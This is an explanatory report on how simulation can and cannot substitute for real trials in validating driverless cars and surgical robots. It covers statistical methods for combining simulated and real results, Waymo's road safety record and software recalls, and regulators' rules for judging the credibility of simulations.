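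Statisticians call this use of a related, cheaper measurement a control variate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied it to driving and to a walking robot. If $F_i$ is the real result of trial $i$, $G_i$ the simulated result of the same trial, and $G'_j$ the result of an extra simulated trial, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j,$$

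where $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ the number of extra simulated trials, and $\beta$ sets how much the simulator influences the result. With the best $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results of individual trials. As the number of simulated trials grows, the variance falls towards a lower limit of $1-\rho^2$ times its original value.

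| Correlation $\rho$ | Share of the variance that remains | What 50 real trials are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 55 trials |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67 trials |
| 0.8 | 36% | 139 trials |
| 0.95 | 10% | 513 trials |

The correlations that researchers report for particular simulators usually compare the average success rates of different policies, so they are not the $\rho$ in this formula.

Prediction-powered inference works on the same principle. Its basic form fixes $\beta$ at 1, as in the example with the 50 trials, so a poor simulator can make the estimate less precise than one from the real trials alone. If real and simulated results vary equally, unlimited simulation multiplies the estimate's variance by $2(1-\rho)$, which is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.3.

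### What the savings look like in practice

Luo and colleagues estimated a car's average nearest distance to another vehicle using 138 recordings of real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated reconstruction. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 further simulated drives, the 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. Even with a perfect simulator, the estimate could not have been more precise than one from 919 real drives, the sum of the 138 pairs and the 781 further simulated drives.

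For the walking robot, the researchers estimated how far its speed differed from the commanded speed. The correlation between the simulated and real errors was only 0.07, so adding 400 simulated runs to 200 pairs of simulated and real runs reduced the variance of the estimate by about 0.3%. They then trained a small network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, so the variance ended up only about 6% below its original value.

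Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They tested one policy on 60 objects from five starting positions each, scored partial successes, and repeated the tests in simulation. The average real and simulated scores per object had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, which saved just over a quarter of the real trials.

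The control variates formula would suggest a larger saving at that correlation. The saving was smaller partly because the researchers used intervals that remain valid for small samples. These intervals have to allow for large simulator errors that 60 pairs may have missed. The researchers warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* are not guaranteed to stay valid for small samples, because a small sample can underestimate the variance. In their own tests, such intervals could miss the true value more often as the number of simulated trials increased.

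For a second policy, the saving depended heavily on which tests were included. With objects in four possible starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation results distinguished the hardest position from the other three but did not predict the smaller differences among those three.

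#### When trials can't be paired

Researchers often can't reproduce a real trial exactly in simulation. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the real result from a description of the situation, such as an image of the scene. The training data can come from simulators, older policies or other countries. Researchers then use the real trials to measure the network's error, as they did the simulator's.

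In one test, researchers estimated how often a robot succeeded at stacking blocks. They had 100 real runs, 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy, and 200 photographs of block arrangements that the robot had not attempted. The method made the estimate more precise without any matched pairs of real and simulated runs. Its largest gain came in a driving test, where one kind of simulation took the place of real driving. There it reduced variance by 38.4%, which makes 200 trials as precise as about 325.

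#### Betting on the next result

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators but does not count simulation results as evidence. Its method builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026).

For each possible success rate $\mu$, the method imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against $\mu$. Before each real trial, the method uses the simulators to choose a stake $\lambda$. After the trial, it multiplies the gambler's money by $1+\lambda(y-\mu)$, where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If $\mu$ is the true success rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out any $\mu$ for which the gambler reaches 20 units.

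A bad simulator leads to bad bets, which widen the interval but don't make it invalid. The interval also stays valid if researchers check the result after every trial and stop when they like. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

The method still can't make up for a lack of real trials. A success earns the most when the stake is as large as the rules allow, $\lambda = 1/\mu$, which multiplies the gambler's money by $1/\mu$. After eight successes, the gambler has at most $\mu^{-8}$ units, which reaches 20 only if $\mu$ is below about 69%. A failure rate of up to 31% therefore remains possible, the same limit as in the calculation without a simulator.

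### The conditions for combining results

The most important condition is that the real trials represent actual use. The extra simulated trials, or the photographs in the block-stacking test, must represent it too. If surgeons try a robot only on patients with clear anatomy, the real trials measure the simulator's error only on clear anatomy. The simulator may be much less accurate for scarred or inflamed tissue, and the correction will not account for that error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val* that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or safety-critical situations, which breaks this condition unless they adjust for it.

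Badithela and colleagues could meet this requirement only approximately. They treated about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, as representative of everything the robot might have to pick up. They took the additional simulated objects from a different collection, after removing items unlike the real ones.

The trials also have to be independent and test the same version of the policy. Researchers should not tune the simulator on the same real trials they use to measure its error. A simulator tuned until it reproduces 50 operations will have almost no error on those 50, even if it is very inaccurate on others.

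### Why rare harms defeat the method

At a correlation of 0.8, the formula suggests that 360 real operations could replace the 1,000 needed to show an injury rate below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, researchers would expect about one injury in 360 operations, and they can't measure a correlation from one injury. If there are no injuries in 50 operations, every real result is the same, so the formula sets $\beta$ to zero and gives an injury rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The rule of three gives the correct upper bound of about 6%.

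Even a researcher who knew the correlation would gain little, because it tends to fall as the harm becomes rarer. The simulator in the earlier example reproduced 90% of real injuries and showed a false one in 2% of harmless runs. With the real injury rate at 1%, as in that example, the correlation is about 0.52, and 1,000 real operations provide as much information as almost 1,400 would without the simulator. If the real rate is 0.1%, false alarms outnumber reproduced injuries by more than 20 to 1. The correlation falls to 0.19, and the 1,000 operations provide only as much information as about 1,040 would.

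Engineers can get higher correlations by measuring something that varies in every trial, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle or the force on the tissue. This is partly why the intersection drives worked so well. However, these methods estimate averages, which can improve even as the danger grows. For example, a surgical robot could pull more gently in most operations but still occasionally pull hard enough to tear a vessel. Both *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* leave measures of such extreme outcomes to future work.

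## What does the road record of driverless cars say about simulation?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo trained and tested the software partly in simulation, so this record is a check on what those methods produce. It shows how often the cars crash and which faults reached the road despite the testing.

### Waymo's crash rates

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from the reductions it publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the human crash rate as exact.

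| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The figure in the first row is the most easily changed, because Waymo counts a crash in that row only when a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case as unknown until it has the report. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

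The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its own cars drive. It also adjusts the benchmark's injury crash rate upward, because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not make this correction in the other two rows, which probably understates its advantage there.

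The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it, and they make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those where human drivers ran into Waymo's cars.

Waymo does this analysis itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, presented the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the record stood at 56.7 million miles. Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo offers its mileage and crash lists for download, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter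 Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports two reservations from analysts: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The first limits where the result applies. A low crash rate in Phoenix is weak evidence of safety on a snowy road in Minnesota, and Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall.

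Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a reasonable answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one would need a comparison with careful drivers. The nearest substitute comes from insurance claims. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars.

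A robotaxi also drives some of its miles empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hours its cars drive because the mileage data are annual averages.

The most important limitation for judging simulation is that Waymo pools the data from all its software versions. If one release introduces a fault and a later one removes it, the average over 271 million miles hardly changes.

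### Deaths

Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. It counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not publish a separate death rate.

Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that a car would need to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. But that figure is based on the US death rate for all roads, including freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The test is also hard to pass, even for a car that is safer than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a car twice as safe would have only a 23% chance of driving that far without a death. The record therefore settles the question of injuries in these cities and gives strong evidence on serious injuries, but it does not settle the question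 of deaths.

### Fatal crashes replayed in simulation

Waymo used simulation to make a claim about deaths long before it had this mileage. In 2021 Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. Waymo reports that the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the initiator, the driver whose action began the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react.

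The first result follows largely from how the software works. Waymo designs it not to speed, and it can't be drunk or distracted, so it would rarely start the crashes that speeding or drunk drivers start. The second result is a harder test, but it depends on how accurately the researchers reconstructed speeds and positions and on what they assumed the other driver would do.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) shows how such assumptions enter a related kind of simulation. When a safety driver took over from the software during a test drive, Waymo wanted to know whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Its engineers proceeded as follows:

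1. Give the software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover.
2. Simulate where the software would have driven the car.
3. Check whether the simulated car overlaps at any moment with the recorded position of anyone else.
4. If it does, simulate how the other person would have reacted.

The last step is needed because recorded drivers can't react to what the simulated car does. Whether the event counts as a collision depends on the model of human reactions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes modeling those reactions as an area of active research, and concludes that neither simulation nor real driving is enough alone to decide whether a car is ready.

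After its first million miles without a human driver, Waymo (2023) cited the fatal-crash study among its evidence that the software could reduce injuries and deaths. By today's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes in a million miles, so the road record could not yet support or contradict the claim. Waymo has since driven 92 million miles in the Phoenix area and had about one serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about nine. That agrees with the direction of the simulated result, but a count of one is compatible with a true reduction of only about 40%, and most of the miles were driven with later software than the study used.

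A simulation that starts from a real conflict can also leave out whether the car was cautious enough beforehand. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* reports that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and Waymo says that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. NHTSA, which records minor injuries, is investigating whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. The starting speed matters a great deal because, under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to distance. Since $17^2 - 6^2 \approx 16^2$, a car that began braking at the same point from 16 mph would have stopped at about the point of impact.

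Replaying human crashes can test whether the software avoids the mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that people seldom make. Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 involved several of the latter.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of the media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases. In one of them, NPR reports, a student was still in the road.

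Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA, and which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars detected the buses and stopped or began to stop. But the software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In some cases it classified the car as being in the way and drove it past the stop arm.

That feature predated the fault, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus. Engineers who tested the feature and the new prediction method separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

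Waymo's monitoring recorded a case involving a school bus on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such cases. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the faulty release probably covered around 16 million miles, or more than a million for each citation. A test drive of 100,000 miles would probably have led to no citations. A simulator can repeat such an encounter as often as engineers like, but it would have exposed this fault only if the simulated bus had prompted the same wrong prediction.

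Waymo says it had successfully validated the correction, but the violations continued. The Austin school district's police chief described a video from 1 December in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further cases from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

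### Freeway closures

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the next set of freeway incidents. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. Waymo attributes these cases to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. An internal committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving, and in June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles.

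Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area cases happened on another. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. Treating miles as independent trials leaves out this risk.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. One car also tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the hard shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo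 then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, although it did not yet have a remedy. It described the cause only as unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it.

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the problem could not have shown up in a count of injury crashes. Waymo's published comparison also excludes freeways.

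### A police officer out of sight

On the same day, Waymo recalled the same number of vehicles over a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car detected the officer's signal and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that had emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account, and Reuters' shorter report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees with it.

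Once the officer was out of sight, the car acted as if the instruction had lapsed, whereas a person would have remembered it. Engineers could easily stage this in a simulator or on a test track once they had thought of it. It needs only an officer, a signal and a lorry that blocks the view. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished in November.

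### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

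The perception software had therefore detected the hazard. The error was in the later decision to slow down instead of stopping. Waymo says the defect occurs only on faster roads. Stopping there risks a collision from behind, which may be why the software kept the car moving, but the company has not given a reason.

Waymo had announced its World Model simulator about two months earlier. One scene it showed was a suburban cul-de-sac under still flood water, with furniture floating in it. Waymo presented such scenes as preparation for rare events, but it did not describe what the software did in the flooded street or what it should have done.

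To test a car in a flood, a simulator has to generate the flood and also calculate what happens to a car that drives into it. Simulated camera and lidar data can show water convincingly without any calculation of when the tyres lose their grip or the car begins to float. Without that calculation, the simulator could show a car driving safely across a river.

The engineers then need a rule for deciding whether the car passed. If they count only collisions, a car that drives slowly into deep water passes, because it hits nothing. They also need to test varied conditions. Five depths, four speeds of current, four approach speeds, and the presence or absence of a car behind make 160 combinations, and one video shows only one of them. A quiet cul-de-sac also differs from a 40 mph road with moving water. Depth is especially hard to handle because the surface may look the same over 10 cm of water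 as over 60 cm, so the car has to act without knowing how deep the water is.

The accident does not prove that Waymo's simulations missed the fault. Several different histories would fit the public record:

| What may have happened before the accident | Where the error would lie |
|---|---|
| Nobody simulated deep water on a fast road | The choice of scenarios |
| The simulated car drove in, and the test counted this as a pass | The pass mark |
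| The simulated car stopped where the real one did not | The realism of the simulator |
| The simulated car failed, but Waymo judged the event too rare to delay the release | The decision to release |

NHTSA's form has a space for the cause of the defect, but it is empty in the published flood, school-bus and construction-zone reports, and none of them mentions simulation. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Waymo needs a better simulator, more scenarios or a stricter pass mark.

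Waymo's first response needed none of these. On the day of the accident, it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars may drive. This makes a car less likely to encounter deep water on a fast road, but Waymo did not report changing what a car does if it encounters some anyway. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

### Other operators

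No other US operator has a record comparable to Waymo's. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* notes that Zoox and Tesla have yet to match Waymo's scale. GearCrushers reports a federal investigation of Avride, a smaller company, after 16 crashes, but doesn't give the distance driven or the severity of the crashes.

The 16 crashes can't be turned into a rate without the distance driven. Over 5 million miles, the rate would be 3.2 per million, about the same as the US average of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. Over 1 million miles, it would be about five times that average. Even if the distance were known, the comparison would be unfair to the company, because operators must report minor contacts that human drivers would never report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle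 crashes, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

### What only the road can check

Driving on public roads exposes the cars to floods, school buses and police officers at their real frequency and in combinations that no developer chose. It also tests the whole service, including the maps, the weather restrictions and the staff who advise the cars remotely. These parts mattered as much in the recalls as the driving software did.

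Crash rates can reveal a fault only after release, though, and rarer harms take longer to detect. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars now cover about 50 million miles a quarter. At the present rate, that means about 34 injury crashes a quarter. If a new release doubled that rate, Waymo would see the change within a quarter. Serious-injury crashes occur only about once every two quarters, so a release that doubled those alone could run for years before the increase was detectable. For that kind of fault, a developer has to rely on testing before release and on investigating individual events.

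If developers published their simulated predictions, anyone could also test the simulator by comparing them with the crashes that followed on the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes simulated deployments that estimate a collision rate before the software goes into service. The files on Waymo's Safety Impact page cover real crashes, mileage and human benchmarks, but include no simulated predictions.

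## What do regulators accept from simulation?

Waymo does not publish evidence that its simulated results match reality, but a regulator can demand it. Regulators of cars and medical devices now have rules for judging such evidence. They accept simulated results if the developer provides a credibility assessment, a documented judgement of whether the simulation can be trusted for one stated use.

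### How the UN rules combine different tests

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in which most large car markets agree on vehicle standards. The forum's approach to automated driving combines five sources of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving* (2022) describes the approach at an earlier stage.

| Source | What it adds | What it can miss |
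|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of variations of a situation, including ones too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator gets wrong or leaves out |
| Track tests | The real car in a controlled, repeatable situation | Most situations, because each takes time to set up |
| Road tests | Real traffic that nobody has scripted | Rare events |
| Audit | Whether the company has a sound process for finding and fixing hazards | Faults that a sound process still overlooks |
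| In-service monitoring | Faults that appear only in a large fleet | Nothing that happens often, but the public is exposed first |

The manufacturer brings the results together in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm analysis, contrasts this with setting a single performance threshold. The standard is a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on company safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

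An assessor then runs tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal on how to interpret the rules. The proposal would let assessors run some of these tests in simulation, as long as each test stays within what the simulator can represent. Assessors could also change the starting conditions and request more evidence. A manufacturer that had tuned its software to a fixed list of scenarios would find such tests harder to pass.

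### What makes a driving simulator credible

The rules apply to the whole toolchain, meaning all the programs that together produce a simulated result, such as the models of the vehicle, sensors and traffic. A June 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The EU already has detailed rules of this kind in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They divide credibility into five properties:

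- **capability**: what the toolchain can represent, and the risks of relying on it;
- **accuracy**: how closely it reproduces measured data;
- **correctness**: whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- **usability**: what training and experience its users need;
- **fitness for purpose**: whether it suits the test and the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work.

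The manufacturer also has to consider how strongly the simulated results influence the safety decision and how badly an error could hurt someone. The United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains too, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written technical guidance on how to assess it.

Suppose a manufacturer tests emergency braking for a pedestrian dummy on a track and repeats the tests in simulation. The simulated car stops up to 0.3 m further from the dummy than the real one does. The manufacturer then simulates hundreds of variations not run on the track. If the car stops 0.8 m short of the dummy in one of them, the pass is believable, because the known error would still leave at least half a metre. If it stops 0.2 m short, the real car might have hit the dummy. Neither result is credible evidence of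 how the car would brake on a wet road if all the track tests were on a dry one.

Regulators have not yet settled how large such a margin should be. The UN forum is considering virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in its other vehicle regulations, using the new rules for automated driving as a model. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that a workshop in May 2026 left uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels to be agreed. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a later workshop still listed them as open issues.

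### Where the car rules apply

#### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the forum approved the same technical requirements under two treaties with different legal effects. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so once one country approves a car, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. Their version, Regulation No. 185, was still a draft when the United Nations notified member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted and enters into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. The agreement has 62 parties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 would have to object by the end of January 2027. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

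The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs reports that their version, a Global Technical Regulation, entered the treaty's registry on the day of the vote. A country that votes for such a regulation has to start its own process for considering it but does not have to adopt it. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro, which sells driving simulators, is therefore right only about countries that bring the rules into their own law.

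#### The European Union

The EU acted before the UN. Regulation 2022/1426 has let authorities approve fully automated vehicles since 2022, and its Annex III sets out how they assess these vehicles. The European Commission amended that annex in 2026 and added separate requirements for automated valet parking.

The 2022 text also gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. No manufacturer can drive that far before approval, so manufacturers have to rely largely on the safety case, including its simulated results, to argue that a new car meets the target.

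#### The United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and federal law does not require approval before sale. None of those standards specifies how well an automated system must drive. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate, and it can press for a recall once it finds a defect, as it did with Waymo.

Federal policy may change. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft global regulation, partly to decide how the draft might relate to future US rules. A month earlier, in *Technical Translation Research* (2025), the agency had asked for comments on a review of 81 existing standards and how they apply to unconventional vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving. Those standards mostly concern the vehicle itself, so updating them would not create a test of the driving software.

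California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. It can also restrict a service, as it did when it banned Waymo's freeway driving. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. In April 2025 the department proposed also requiring a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars at each testing stage. Even 50,000 miles without an injury would be consistent with an injury rate almost 80 times that of human drivers, so meeting the minimum would show basic competence, but most of the safety claim would need other evidence.

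### How the FDA judges a simulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most new surgical robots before sale. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is its guidance for manufacturers that include simulated results. The guidance builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose name stands for verification and validation. The FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan went through the method at an FDA webinar in January 2024, using the example of a metal implant that might crack:

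1. **State the question of interest.** This is a question about the real world, and a narrow one. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. "Does the implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst load we expect?" is precise enough.
2. **Define the context of use.** The manufacturer describes what it simulates, how the results help to answer the question, and what other evidence it will use.
3. **Assess the model risk.** This combines two judgements. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is what happens, usually to the patient, if the answer is wrong.
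4. **Set credibility goals.** For each aspect of the evidence, the manufacturer ranks possible levels of rigour and chooses one to match the risk. In a bench test, for example, it could compare the simulation with one physical sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion.
5. **Gather the evidence and judge it.** The manufacturer decides whether the results support this use of the model, and writes a report.

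The full framework has nine steps because it separates making a plan from carrying it out and recommends discussing the plan with the FDA in between.

The evidence includes verification and validation. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical error is, and it needs no real-world data. Validation compares the results with real measurements that the developers did not use to build the model. A simulator that matches the recordings used to tune it has passed a calibration test. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) lists calibration as a separate and often complementary kind of evidence.

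V&V 40 assumes that manufacturers can validate a model with controlled bench tests. The guidance extends the method to animal, clinical and population data, which matters for surgery because a bench test cannot reproduce a bleeding organ. But FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* lists a lack of measurements from living people among the main obstacles, and adds that many models already in use have not been rigorously evaluated.

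#### Learned simulators fall outside the guidance

The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, but not statistical or machine-learning models (FDA, 2023). It therefore applies to the finite-element model of rabbit organs from Seoul National University Hospital but not to Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, which learned from recordings how a surgical scene changes. When a simulator combines physics with a neural network, Pathmanathan advises separating the parts as far as possible and using the guidance only for the physics.

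A manufacturer can still submit results from world models as evidence, but it has to work out with the FDA how to show that the results are credible. The agency's draft guidance on AI for drug development was not written for devices, but it starts with the same steps for learned models: defining the question of interest, defining the context of use and assessing model risk.

Some of the method would carry over to a surgical world model. A developer can state a narrow question, assess the risk, and compare predictions with new recordings. Verification is harder. Engineers can check a finite-element program against an equation with a known exact solution, but a world model has no equation of tissue motion to check against. Engineers could confirm that the network runs as designed and still not know whether it has learned how a vessel tears.

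The evidence also goes out of date when developers retrain the model. NVIDIA's two surgical world models erred in opposite directions, so a credibility assessment of the first would have been misleading if applied to the second.

### One simulator, two levels of risk

The same simulator can need very different evidence depending on its use. Suppose a company has trained three policies to pull a gallbladder aside so that a surgeon can see the ducts. It has a physics-based tissue simulator and plans a trial in 20 live pigs. It could use the simulator to choose a policy for the trial, or it could try to use simulated results to justify skipping the trial and going straight to patients.

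| Step | Choosing a policy for the trial | Replacing the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which of the three policies pulls most gently? | Does the chosen policy stay below the force that tears tissue in the patients we plan to treat? |
| Context of use | Ranks the policies, alongside tests on tissue outside the body; the pig trial then tests the winner | Provides the only evidence about living tissue |
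| Model influence | Low to medium | High |
| Decision consequence | Low: a wasted trial or an injured animal | High: serious injury or death of a patient |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Credibility goal | Correct ranking on several tissue samples | Accurate forces and injuries across the range of patients, with a stated uncertainty |
| Validation | Run the policies on tissue outside the body and compare the order | Compare forces, movement, tearing and bleeding with new measurements from living animals, in numbers large enough for statistics |

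These ratings are judgements, but they follow the FDA's explanation that model influence may be low when animal data are also available and high when simulation is the only source of evidence.

The required accuracy changes as well. Suppose the simulator predicts peak pulls of 2.0, 2.4 and 3.5 newtons for the three policies, and real pulls are 30% stronger, at about 2.6, 3.1 and 4.6 newtons. The ranking is still correct, so the error doesn't matter when the company is choosing a policy. But if the weakest tissue tears at 2.5 newtons, the gentlest policy will look safe for every patient when it isn't. The company could make this mistake even with a simulator that had passed every test in the first column.

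The low rating in the first column depends on the pig trial catching a bad choice of policy. The trial will catch a policy that often injures tissue, but a policy that injures one animal in 20 on average has a 36% chance of getting through 20 animals without an injury. If the company expects the simulator to screen out such policies too, the simulator has more influence than the low rating implies, and the company should raise the credibility goal.

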